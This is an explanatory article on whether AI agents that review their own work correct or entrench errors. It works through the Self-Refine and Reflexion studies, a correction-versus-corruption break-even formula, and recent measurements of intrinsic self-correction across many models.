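# Do AI agents that review their own work correct their errors or entrench them?

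## What is a reflection loop, and what counts as correcting or entrenching an error?

A reflection loop is a cycle in which an AI agent produces work, reviews it, and uses the review to revise the work or guide its next attempt. These agents run on large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build reflection loops because models make mistakes, human checkers are slow and expensive, and asking the model to review its work costs very little. Researchers disagree about whether this review removes the mistakes.

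*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) reproduces one failure and recovery in full. The agent worked in ALFWorld, a household simulated in text, and had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On the first try, it found a mug on desk 1, where the lamp also stood. It picked up the mug, went to desk 2 to look for a lamp, and twice tried to use the lamp that was now out of reach. The simulator returned "Nothing happens" and the attempt failed. The agent then wrote itself a note that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second try, using the note, it went straight to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp and completed the task.

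The agent was wrong in that note to blame the order of search, since it picked up the mug first again on the successful try. The note helped because it recorded where the lamp was. So a note can work even when its diagnosis is poor, but an agent can just as easily store a poor diagnosis with nothing useful attached. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined logs of Reflexion agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo. In one case, the task was to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but the agent had written 14 notes about a tomato and a microwave, even though the simulator had restated the correct task at the start of every attempt.

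### What the agent has in front of it

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next. On each call, it receives a text, called the context, and continues it. The model can use only what is in that text and what training left in its weights. The text also has a maximum length, called the context window. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) therefore treats the context window as the agent's working memory.

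The context consists of messages, or turns, each with a role. A system message holds the developer's standing instructions, user messages hold requests, and assistant messages hold what the model wrote earlier. Some of the model's messages are requests to use a tool, such as a program that runs code or opens a file. The surrounding software executes the request and adds the result to the context as another message. An agent is a model running in this cycle of action and result, and its trajectory is the raw record of the actions and responses in one attempt. Roles matter for self-review because they mark who wrote a passage. If a developer pastes a model's own answer into a user message, the answer is presented to the model as someone else's work.

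An agent loses its context when a session ends, but its files remain. In the worked example in *Memory tool*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, a user asks for help with a customer service ticket. Claude, Anthropic's model, requests a listing of its memory directory and opens a file of customer service guidelines it finds there before replying. The interface automatically adds an instruction to the system message to check the memory directory before doing anything else and to assume that the context may vanish at any moment. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, every conversation opens with notes that Claude wrote in earlier ones.

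Du puts the arrangement into two lines:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t, the agent's policy π chooses an action a based on the current input x, what the reading function R retrieves from memory M, and the goals g. The writing function U then updates the memory using the input, the action, the environment's feedback o, and any reward r. The agent's actions determine what it writes to memory, which then shapes its later actions, so, as Du observes, a single bad entry can do damage for many steps afterwards.

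### Where review happens

The earliest point at which an agent can review its work is inside a single reasoning trace. Many models write out long intermediate working before they give a final answer, and they may go back over a step while all the working so far is still in the context.

A model can also review its answer in a second turn, after finishing it. The application returns the draft and asks the model to criticize it, then revise it. The model has taken no further steps in the task since writing the draft, and it can compare the draft with the original request line by line.

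An agent that acts in an environment can review its work between attempts. After each attempt, the environment resets and the agent starts again with a note about what went wrong. An agent's reflective memory consists of the lessons, rules or diagnoses it writes about past attempts and reads before later ones.

Finally, notes stored from a review can be used in later sessions, in other tasks and even by other agents. In May 2026 Anthropic released a research preview of a function called dreaming. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes it as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored memory, looks for recurring mistakes and rewrites the memory accordingly. Developers can let it update the memory automatically or inspect the changes first. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, one run reads an existing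 memory store and up to 100 past sessions, then builds a new store without changing the old one.

A mistaken rule in a shared store reaches every session that loads it, whereas an error inside a single trace can end with that trace. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), another survey of agent memory, describes a stored reflection as an independent entry, separate from the trajectory that produced it. The survey counts this as a gain because it also removes the trajectory's noise. But an agent that later reads only the lesson cannot check it against what happened.

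### Self-Refine: one model in three parts

Much of the later work follows two designs from March 2023. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) reviews finished answers, using the same model M for every step. The steps are as follows:

1. The model receives the task x with a prompt for a first draft, and produces y₀.
2. It receives the task and the draft with a second prompt that asks for feedback, and produces a criticism fb₀.
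3. It receives the task, every earlier draft and every earlier criticism, with a third prompt that asks for an improved version, and produces y₁.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the feedback contains a signal to stop or the loop reaches its limit, at most four rounds in these experiments.

The prompts contain worked examples that steer the model towards feedback that names a specific fault and a specific fix. For a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, the feedback was that the loop is slow and that the formula n(n+1)/2 would be better, and the revision used the formula. Specificity mattered a lot in some tasks. When ChatGPT was asked to reverse the sentiment of reviews, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

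Apart from those examples, the loop received no outside feedback, such as results from running the code or a correct answer. The average gain across seven tasks and three OpenAI models of the time was still about 20 percentage points. Most of it came from tasks where answers are judged by readers' preferences or by how many of the stated requirements they meet. GPT-4's score for dialogue responses rose from 25.4 to 74.6, though GPT-4 was also the judge (according to the paper, its verdicts had a 71% correlation with people's). Its score on school mathematics barely changed, from 92.9 to 93.1. Madaan and colleagues attributed this to a failure to detect errors. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics was that everything looked good. When an external source identified the wrong answers, the gain in mathematics exceeded five points.

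### Reflexion: a note carried into the next attempt

Shinn and colleagues moved the review to the gap between attempts and split the work among an Actor, an Evaluator and a Self-Reflection model. The Actor attempts the task and produces a trajectory. The Evaluator scores the trajectory, often only as pass or fail. The Self-Reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and the existing notes, then writes a short note on what went wrong and what to try instead. This note is added to the memory, which holds between one and three notes, and the Actor starts the task over with the notes in its context. The loop ends when the Evaluator passes an attempt. No weights change, so the agent learns only through the notes. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (October 2026) still uses this design, with a memory of at most three notes.

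Reflexion, which people often cite as a demonstration that agents learn from their own criticism, based that criticism on signals that differed from task to task.

| Task | Sign of failure | Where it came from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld household tasks (GPT-3) | The same action and response more than three times, or over 30 actions | A hand-written rule | 130 of 134 tasks solved |
| HotPotQA, questions that need several documents (GPT-4 with search) | The answer does not match the correct one | The answer key | 39% to 51% on 100 questions |
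| HumanEval, short Python functions (GPT-4) | A failed test, out of at most six | Tests the agent wrote, which a computer then ran | 80.1% to 91.0% |

In a second version of the ALFWorld experiment, a language model's verdict replaced the hand-written rule.

The HumanEval result is the best known, and the paper reports its baseline inconsistently. The main results table lists GPT-4 at 80.1% for a single attempt without reflection, which a second table rounds to 0.80, but the analysis gives 82%. The gain from reflection is therefore nine to eleven points. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the score fell with reflection from 80.1% to 77.1%. Shinn and colleagues attributed the drop to the agent's tests. A program that passed all of them was wrong 1.4% of the time on HumanEval and 16.3% of the time on MBPP, and the loop ends early when a wrong program passes.

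Their most useful experiment for separating the effects of tests and written reflection used the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. Adding tests without reflection left the rate at 60%, and adding both raised it to 68%. Adding reflection without tests lowered it to 52%, because the agent could not tell when a program was already correct and kept editing it. Eight points is only four programs out of 50, so the sizes of these differences mean little, but the pattern suggests that reflection helped only when it was based on test results.

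Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, defined intrinsic self-correction as revision in which the model gets no new information, such as test results, tool output, search results, human comments or correct answers. Later work follows this definition. Self-Refine is intrinsic, but Reflexion on HotPotQA is not, because its loop stops as soon as the answer matches the key. Correct answers are therefore never reviewed, so review cannot make them wrong. An outside signal is information about the quality of the work that does not come from the agent's own judgement. Tests that the model writes itself are only partly an outside signal. Running them shows whether the program crashes, which does not depend on the model's opinion, but the model decides what output each test expects. If it has misread the problem, it may write the same mistake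 into both the program and the tests.

### Four outcomes, and two ways of staying wrong

A round of review starts from a right or a wrong answer and ends with one.

| Before review | Right after review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Preserved | Corrupted |
| Wrong | Corrected | Still wrong |

The correction rate, c, is the share of wrong answers that a round turns into right ones. The corruption rate, γ, is the share of right answers that it turns into wrong ones. Accuracy alone doesn't show either rate. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and review fixes 6 of the 20 wrong ones and breaks 6 of the 80 right ones. Then c is 30%, γ is 7.5%, and accuracy is 80% before and after, even though 12 answers changed between right and wrong. Huang and colleagues broke down their results in a similar way. They also counted separately the wrong answers that changed into different wrong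 answers. In these cases, the reviewer either detected a problem or changed the answer without good reason, and it had no better answer to offer.

"Still wrong" covers two situations that call for different remedies. An error merely persists if the review leaves it as hard to fix as before, and is entrenched if the review makes it harder to fix by endorsing it, storing it or building on it. We can tell them apart by removing the review and seeing whether the agent does better. Dixit and colleagues did this for 16 ALFWorld tasks on which the agent had kept repeating near-identical notes. With its memory wiped before each attempt, the agent solved two tasks on the first try that had taken it seven and eight attempts with its notes. It still failed the other 14 within ten attempts, including the tomato task. The notes had certainly entrenched the agent's false belief about that task, but wiping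 them was not enough to get the mug cooled.

### Why errors might wash out, and why they might not

One reason to expect self-review to correct errors is that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. People who can't solve a sudoku can still check that a completed one obeys the rules. A reviewer can also see the finished draft, which the writer could not. Madaan and colleagues asked models to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, where a missing concept is easier to spot afterwards than to avoid while writing. GPT-4's score rose from 15 to 45 with self-review. If each round corrects some of the remaining errors and introduces few new ones, repeated rounds should leave fewer errors. Shinn and colleagues acknowledged that Reflexion relies on the model's ability to evaluate itself and has no guarantee of success, but they expected it to improve as models did.

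The opposing argument is that the reviewer shares the producer's faults because they are the same model. A model that has a date wrong will probably approve it on review. Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct its answer didn't give the correct one to begin with. They argue that a good first prompt should already draw out the model's best response, so asking it to find problems adds no knowledge and may lead it to abandon a right answer. In their 2023 tests on reasoning questions, accuracy mostly fell when models reviewed their answers without outside feedback. In *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, an article in Communications of the ACM, Ryo Kamoi of Penn State University identifies error detection as the bottleneck, and Liangming Pan of the University of Arizona reports that models favour their own output more strongly with each round of self-correction.

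The sudoku argument shows that checking can be easy for someone who knows the rules and applies them afresh, but the second camp worries about a checker who has the rules wrong in the same way as the solver. How much a model's errors in reviewing overlap with its errors in producing is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by model. In Pan's experiments, the larger models were less partial to their own output and better at fixing their mistakes, which hints at such variation.

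## When does another round of review raise accuracy, and when does it lower it?

The correction rate and the corruption rate are all we need to work out what a round of review does to accuracy. Suppose a share a₀ of an agent's answers is right before review. Review breaks a share γ of these, so a₀(1 − γ) of all answers stay right. It also fixes a share c of the wrong answers, which adds (1 − a₀)c. Accuracy after the round is therefore:

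a₁ = a₀(1 − γ) + (1 − a₀)c

If a₀ is the accuracy before review, c is the fraction of wrong answers that review corrects, and γ is the fraction of right answers that it makes wrong, then review changes accuracy by (1 − a₀)c − a₀γ. Review raises accuracy when a₀ is below s = c/(c + γ) and lowers it when a₀ is above s. When a₀ equals s, review corrects as many answers as it breaks, so accuracy doesn't change.

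If the agent keeps reviewing and the two rates don't change, accuracy also ends up at s. Subtracting s from both sides of the equation gives a₁ − s = (1 − c − γ)(a₀ − s), so each round multiplies the distance from s by the same factor. After t rounds:

aₜ = s + (1 − c − γ)ᵗ(a₀ − s)

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same formula in different notation. It implies that the starting accuracy has no effect on the final accuracy, and that a reviewer that changes many answers reaches s quickly, whether s is high or low. If c and γ added up to more than 1, accuracy would overshoot s and alternate above and below it, but Yang and colleagues report that the factor lies between 0 and 1 in practice, so this doesn't happen.

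### A worked example

If each round of review fixes 20% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of right ones, accuracy moves toward s = 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05), or 80%, and each round closes a quarter of the remaining gap.

| Rounds of review | Model that starts at 60% | Model that starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 65.0% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 68.8% | 85.6% |
| 5 | 75.3% | 82.4% |
| 10 | 78.9% | 80.6% |

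Out of 100 answers, the weaker model gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Review makes 3 of the right answers wrong and corrects 8 of the wrong ones, a net gain of 5. The stronger model gets 90 right and 10 wrong, so review at the same rates makes 4.5 right answers wrong on average and corrects 2, a net loss of 2.5.

Once accuracy reaches 80% it stays flat, but review still breaks four right answers and fixes four wrong ones in every round.

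### Why the same reviewer can help a weak model and harm a strong one

The reviewer in the example is equally good in both columns, but the strong model loses accuracy because it starts with many right answers for the reviewer to break and few wrong ones to fix. According to *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026), review raises accuracy only if c is more than a₀/(1 − a₀) times γ. That multiplier is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. So if a model is 95% accurate, a reviewer that breaks more than one in 19 of its right answers will lower its accuracy even if it fixes every error.

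In 2023 tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4's score on 200 school mathematics problems fell from 191 to 183 after one round of intrinsic self-correction. Only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so by Reitich's calculation, the review must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones. The totals don't show whether GPT-4 fixed none, some or all of its nine original errors.

The effect of another round of review depends on how accurate the model was beforehand. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports results for two open-weight models (models that anyone can download) that each corrected 35% of their errors, Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics and Llama-3.1-70B on yes/no reading questions. The smaller model also changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points because it started at only 17%. The larger model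 spoiled just 5.4% of its right answers, yet its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because it started at 89%. The tasks differ, so this isn't a fair comparison of the models, but a developer who looked only at the net changes would wrongly conclude that the smaller model was the more careful reviewer.

In practice, a strong model usually reviews its own work, so the rates at which review fixes wrong answers and spoils correct ones change along with the starting accuracy. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2025) proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors that resist self-correction, whereas weaker models make shallow ones that are easy to fix. If Li is right, a strong model has fewer errors to fix and a lower chance of fixing each one, so review can raise its accuracy only if it very rarely spoils a correct answer.

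### Measuring the rates and reusing them

To measure c and γ, Reitich scores the same tasks before and after a step with the same pass-or-fail rule, such as a match with the correct answer, and counts how many tasks fall into each of the four combinations of pass and fail. The method works for any step that turns one answer into another, including steps that use a different model. The equation for a₁ must hold on the tasks measured, because it only restates those counts. It becomes a prediction that could be wrong when someone applies the rates to new tasks.

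Reitich's main experiment used small open-weight models. One model wrote a worked solution to an arithmetic problem, and another solved the same problem with that solution in its context. The results on 500 problems depended heavily on which model wrote the first solution and which model received it.

| Step | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers corrupted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 sees Mistral's solution | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 | 83.8% to 67.4% |
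| Mistral sees Llama 3.2's solution | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 | 34.6% to 85.2% |

Reitich then generated two more sets of problems, estimated the rates on two of the three sets, and predicted accuracy on the remaining one. The prediction used that set's starting accuracy but none of its results after the step. When Mistral received Llama's solutions, predictions from a single pair of rates for all problems were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points. This was partly luck, because overestimates on some problems cancelled underestimates on others. The problems had five levels of depth, based on how many operations were nested inside one another. When Reitich reweighted the test set so that it contained only one level, the average prediction error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8 points.

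So the rates depend on the mix of tasks, and a developer would have to measure them again if users started asking harder questions. Sorting real questions into suitable groups is also difficult. On GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, Reitich tried six features of the question's wording, including its length and number of sentences, and none produced groups with clearly different rates. Rough estimates can still rule out a bad step. For Llama 3.2 with Mistral's solutions, the rates predicted a loss at every depth, and skipping the step kept average accuracy at 84.9% instead of 64.9%.

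The rates also depend on what is in the reviewer's prompt. Reitich took 357 Python programs by Llama 3.2 that already passed their tests and asked the same model to revise them. Llama broke 28 of them, and it broke 100 when the prompt also contained material written by Mistral. Because all the programs worked at the start, the experiment didn't test whether the extra material would have helped to repair broken ones.

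Agents often run several different steps in a row, so Reitich tested whether rates measured separately for each step can be combined. In the test, Mistral answered a problem, answered it again after seeing Llama's solution, and passed the result to Qwen 2.5, which kept the answer or replaced it. Multiplying the probabilities for the two later steps should give the probabilities for the whole chain if an answer's history doesn't matter. For that to hold, Qwen must be just as likely to keep an answer that Mistral had just corrected as one that was right from the start.

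This held approximately. When all the rates came from the same set of problems, the multiplied probabilities differed from the observed ones by an average of 0.02–0.06, and by at most 0.13. When the rates came from other sets, the average gap grew to 0.10–0.17. It shrank to 0.02–0.03 once Reitich gave less weight to starting states with few answers, which suggests that small samples caused much of it. The errors were still large for some types of problem. In one test, the combined rates overestimated final accuracy by 12 points on pairs of linear equations and by 11 points on the deepest arithmetic.

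### Liu and Meng's model of repeated self-review

*Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, by Liu and Meng, applies the same two rates to a model that repeatedly revises its own answers. Reitich cites it as independent work. Liu and Meng treat each answer as a two-state Markov chain, which moves between "correct" and "incorrect" with probabilities that depend only on its current state. They recommend another round only when c/γ is greater than a/(1 − a), where c is the error correction rate and γ is the error introduction rate. This is the same break-even condition.

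Liu and Meng tested seven models on GSM8K, MATH (harder mathematics problems) and StrategyQA (questions that take several steps of reasoning). Only three models avoided a loss: OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini stayed level. GPT-5 was among those that got worse. (The abstract is inconsistent here, since it counts five losers, which would make eight models.)

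Liu and Meng also report that a corruption rate of about 0.5% separated the models that benefited from those that didn't. This can't be a general rule, because the break-even condition also depends on accuracy and the correction rate c. With a corruption rate γ of 0.5%, a model at 95% accuracy needs to correct 9.5% of its errors to break even, but a model at 60% needs to correct less than 1%. Besides the small Llama model, with its corruption rate of 19.1%, Zhang found models that gained accuracy with rates of 1.4% and 4.2%. The 0.5% threshold probably reflects how accurate Liu and Meng's models already were on these tasks.

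Their most informative experiment changed the prompt so that GPT-4o-mini had to verify its answer before revising it. Its corruption rate fell from 2% to zero, and its accuracy rose by 0.2 points instead of falling by 6.2. A 2% corruption rate can lower accuracy by at most two points in one round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. The small gain also fits the formula. When γ is zero, accuracy can't fall, but it rises only as fast as c allows, and GPT-4o-mini evidently corrected very little. Liu and Meng conclude that prompts can prevent the loss, but that real gains need a higher correction rate, which probably has to come from training.

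### What happens when the rates change

The formula for repeated review assumes that c and γ are the same in every round. An earlier version of Liu and Meng's paper, *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?*, defines both rates separately for each round, so the assumption can be checked. Yang and colleagues tested it with eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B. They estimated the rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy. For Llama3-8B, they showed that both rates stayed almost constant. They also set its starting accuracy to values from 0% to 100%, and accuracy always converged to the same level.

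The set-up favoured this result. In each round the model received only the question and its latest answer, so it had no record of earlier rounds that could influence it. An agent that keeps its old drafts and criticisms in its context could be influenced by them. Accuracy could also converge to the same level from any starting point even if questions behave differently. If each question has its own c and γ, it has its own long-run chance of being answered correctly, and the average of those chances still doesn't depend on where the model started.

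Differences between questions matter because review corrects the easy errors first and leaves the hard ones. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong and review never breaks a right one. Ten of the errors have a 40% chance of correction in each round, and the other ten have none. Accuracy can't rise above 90%, but someone who measured only the first round would find an average correction rate of 20% and, assuming that rate held, would expect accuracy to climb towards 100%.

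| Round | Errors left if c stayed at 20% | Errors actually left | Correction rate in that round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 20% |
| 2 | 12.8 | 13.6 | 15% |
| 3 | 10.2 | 12.2 | 11% |
| 5 | 6.6 | 10.8 | 5% |
| 10 | 2.1 | 10.1 | 0.4% |

Accuracy stalls at 90% because no amount of review can fix the ten remaining errors. The result is worse if the reviewer can also replace a right answer with a wrong one on a question whose errors it can't correct. With a 5% risk in each round, 40% of such answers will be wrong after ten rounds, and they will stay wrong.

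Something similar happens with computer programs. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as they repaired their own programs over up to ten attempts, and 53% of the total improvement came at the first attempt. The formula also puts the largest gains first, so this result is consistent with constant rates. But the models had written several initial programs for each task, and a failing program was 36 times more likely to be repaired if another program for the same task had already passed. Repair mostly fixed chance failures on tasks the models could already do, and the correction rate must have been tiny on tasks where every initial program failed.

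A falling correction rate can also be a sign of entrenchment. In the sieve example, no error gets harder to fix, and c falls only because the easy errors have gone. Entrenchment would produce the same curve, so accuracy figures don't show which is happening. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* partly answers this by comparing models that saw only a critique with models that saw the full history of their attempts. Among programs that never recovered, about 49% came back unchanged ten times in a row with the history and about 38% without it, so much of the repetition didn't depend on rereading old attempts. The history made no clear difference to recovery overall, but it lowered the recovery rate by 7.5 points on a harder set of programming problems.

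## Can language models correct their answers with no outside information?

The break-even formula gives the correction and corruption rates a model needs, but it doesn't show whether any model reaches them with only its own draft to go on. In 2023, the first reports suggested that many did. Self-Refine improved results on nearly every task that Madaan and colleagues tried, and further rounds helped. When three models had to fit a list of concepts into a sentence, their average score rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after one round and to 49.7 after three. Kim, Baldi and McAleer reported that a similar loop, called RCI, raised scores by roughly 7 points on GSM8K and 15 points on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge.

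Self-Refine's largest gain was in dialogue, where GPT-4 scored 25.4 before review and 74.6 after it. These scores add up to 100, as do ChatGPT's 40.1 and 59.9, so they appear to be the shares of head-to-head comparisons in which the judge preferred the draft and the revision. If so, the judge chose GPT-4's revision about three times as often as its draft. But a dialogue reply has no correct answer, so this preference can't show whether the model found an error. Scores barely changed in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong.

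### How an answer key can create a gain

Huang and colleagues traced the reported gains on reasoning tasks to the answer key, which RCI and Reflexion used to determine when to stop revising. Using the key this way raises accuracy even if the revisions are random guesses. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 five-option questions right, and it revises an answer by picking at random an option it hasn't tried yet. The 80 right answers are never revised, because the key shows they are correct. A quarter of the 20 wrong answers become right in the first round, and a third of the remaining 15 in the second, which raises accuracy to 90%. Without the key, the model would replace every answer in the first round, and accuracy would fall to 5%.

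In 2023, Huang and colleagues ran the loops both ways, for up to two rounds. They tested GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 GSM8K problems and 1,221 CommonsenseQA questions, and GPT-4 on 200 from each set.

| Model and test | First answer | After review, with the key | After review, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
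| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

On CommonsenseQA, the gains with the key required almost no skill. Starting from GPT-3.5's 75.8%, the random reviewer would reach 87.9%, close to GPT-3.5's actual result. Starting from GPT-4's 82%, it would reach 91%, well above GPT-4's actual result, because GPT-4 tended to keep its first answer. GSM8K answers, by contrast, are numbers that are too hard to guess, so GPT-3.5 must have solved some problems on a second try that it had got wrong on the first. But without the key to stop it from revising correct answers, it spoiled more correct answers than it fixed wrong ones.

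GPT-3.5's collapse on CommonsenseQA had a lot to do with being prompted to find problems with its answer. Many wrong options in that test are loosely relevant to the question, so a model looking for a problem can usually make a case for another option. Huang and colleagues therefore tried milder prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, but none improved either model's score. The best result came from asking GPT-4-Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why. After two rounds, it scored half a point lower than it started on both tests, a difference of one question in 200. With the same prompt, Llama-2 fell from 62% to 41.5% on GSM8K.

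Some of the tasks without an answer key had another flaw. In the sentence-writing task, Madaan and colleagues' first prompt didn't clearly tell the model to use every concept it was given, but the review prompt told it to look for missing ones. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5, whose score rose from 53.0 to 61.1 with review. When they changed the first prompt to ask for all the concepts, the first draft scored 81.8, and review lowered the score to 75.1. The clearer prompt alone improved the score more than review had, which weakens what had looked like the best case for self-review.

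Review should also be compared with other uses of the same computing time. The simplest alternative is self-consistency, in which the model answers the question several times from scratch and the most common answer is chosen. With an earlier release of GPT-3.5, taking the most common of three answers raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 82.5%. This takes three calls to the model, while two rounds of self-correction take five.

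### What a fair test requires

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues turned these objections into conditions and applied them to the wider literature. They call a loop unrealistic if it uses correct answers, since a developer who had the answers wouldn't need the model. They call a comparison unfair if the model could have given a better first answer with the information its reviewer had. Self-Refine's comparisons are unfair in more than one task, because some of its first prompts contained worked examples with the wrong labels while its review prompts contained suitable ones. They also require anyone who claims that a loop beats other methods to compare it with strong alternatives such as voting.

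Under these conditions, Kamoi and colleagues found no major study in which prompting alone produced successful self-correction on general tasks. They made exceptions for tasks where checking is clearly easier than answering. For example, a model that has listed politicians born in New York can check each name with a separate question. It can also check whether an arithmetic puzzle comes out at 24, or whether a sentence contains five required words. They concluded that on most other tasks, models can revise well if they receive reliable criticism but can't reliably produce it themselves.

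The last of those exceptions is less certain than it sounds, because GPT-3.5's review made its concept sentences worse once the first prompt was clear. A model may check an answer badly even when the answer is easy to check in principle.

### Do neutral prompts rescue self-correction?

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, blamed the losses on biased prompts and on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. In one example, they asked GPT-3.5 where you can find a snake in tall grass, and it correctly answered "field". When told to find problems, it reasoned that snakes also live in forests and switched to "tropical forest". When asked instead whether the response was the most appropriate answer, it kept "field".

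The tests covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B at zero temperature, on up to six sets of questions. With the prompts from Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo's average score fell from 89.1% to 80.5% and Llama's from 73.8% to 62.1%. With neutral prompts, all four models gained 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points.

This experiment doesn't use an answer key, so it properly tests intrinsic self-correction, and it shows that much of the earlier accuracy loss came from prompts that pushed models to change their answers. The evidence that models can improve their answers this way is much weaker. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-3.5 went from 75.92% to 76.00%, which would be one more right answer if the set was the same 1,221 questions. The only large gain was on HotpotQA, where GPT-3.5 went from 31% to 47%, and the paper has no error bars. Temperature can't fully explain the earlier losses, because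 Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at temperature zero and both still lost accuracy.

A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that such gains come from reasoning the model could have done the first time. When GPT-3.5 first answered CommonsenseQA questions without writing out any reasoning, it scored 75.35%. A review that made it reason before giving a verdict raised this to 75.92%, the same score it got when the first prompt asked for reasoning. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues themselves compare self-correction to asking for step-by-step reasoning, which fits Huang and colleagues' objection.

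They also report much bigger gains for two Qwen 2.5 models. The 14-billion-parameter version rose from 74.5% to 88.6% on GSM8K with the neutral prompt, but it had started more than ten points below the 3-billion version. A larger model in the same family should do better on school mathematics, so its first answers probably had some fault, perhaps in their format, that any second request would fix. Even the prompt that told it to find problems raised its score to 86.2%.

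In September 2026, Zhang tested the effect of wording by having eleven open-weight models review the same first answers to BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, under five different instructions. Average accuracy fell under all five. The neutral instruction did the least damage and the more forceful ones did more, which supports half of the 2024 reply.

### Does moral self-correction answer the objection?

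Another defence comes from tasks that aim to make a response less biased or toxic. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs*, repeated a general instruction to a model, such as not to rely on stereotypes, for a fixed five or ten rounds. They mainly used Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 for tasks involving images. Performance improved on all six tasks before levelling off, which took about six rounds on the task of making a text less toxic.

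In the first of these rounds, the model received the instruction alongside the original question, so that round wasn't a review. On the tasks about social bias and resisting harmful requests, the score peaked in that round and stayed there, so the whole gain came from a better first prompt. Kamoi and colleagues call it unfair to compare against a model given a weaker first prompt. Later rounds did help with toxic text, but that gain was again measured against a model without the instruction.

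Researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise toxicity from Zephyr's internal activity. Under moral instructions, the signal it measured moved away from toxicity and then levelled off. When they inserted an immoral instruction at rounds 2, 5 and 8, the signal moved back towards toxicity immediately, however many moral instructions had come before. The model seems to have followed its latest instruction and gained little lasting benefit from reviewing its text.

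Levelling off isn't evidence of correction either. If review fixes and introduces errors at constant rates, accuracy levels off whether review helps or harms. The 2024 paper also explicitly excludes reasoning tasks, which the dispute is about. A later version, *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025), narrows the main claim to moral self-correction.

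### Review by 29 open-weight models

Zhang's study, the broadest of the recent ones, tested 29 open-weight models on BoolQ (3,270 reading questions), GSM8K (1,319 questions) and Corr2Cause (2,246 questions), which asks whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. Not every model took every test, so the study has 82 combinations of model and test. One round of review lowered accuracy for most models on BoolQ (20 of 28), but for fewer than half on GSM8K (10 of 28) and Corr2Cause (9 of 26).

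Some models managed a high correction rate and a low corruption rate together:

| Model | Test | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | BoolQ | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GSM8K | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Corr2Cause | 40.1% | 3.3% | +11.2 points |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Corr2Cause | 26.5% | 3.4% | +7.3 points |

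These results are evidence against a blanket claim that models can't correct themselves. It is less clear how much the results depend on models finding errors, because details of the set-up affected the rates. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers on GSM8K both before and after review, but the software kept the old answer whenever the model failed to state a verdict, which happened on 432 problems. The unchanged total may therefore not show that the model chose to leave its right answers alone. Phi-4-reasoning-plus ran out of space on 650 of its 1,319 first attempts at GSM8K and had to answer from unfinished working. A second attempt after a cut-off can succeed without the model finding any error.

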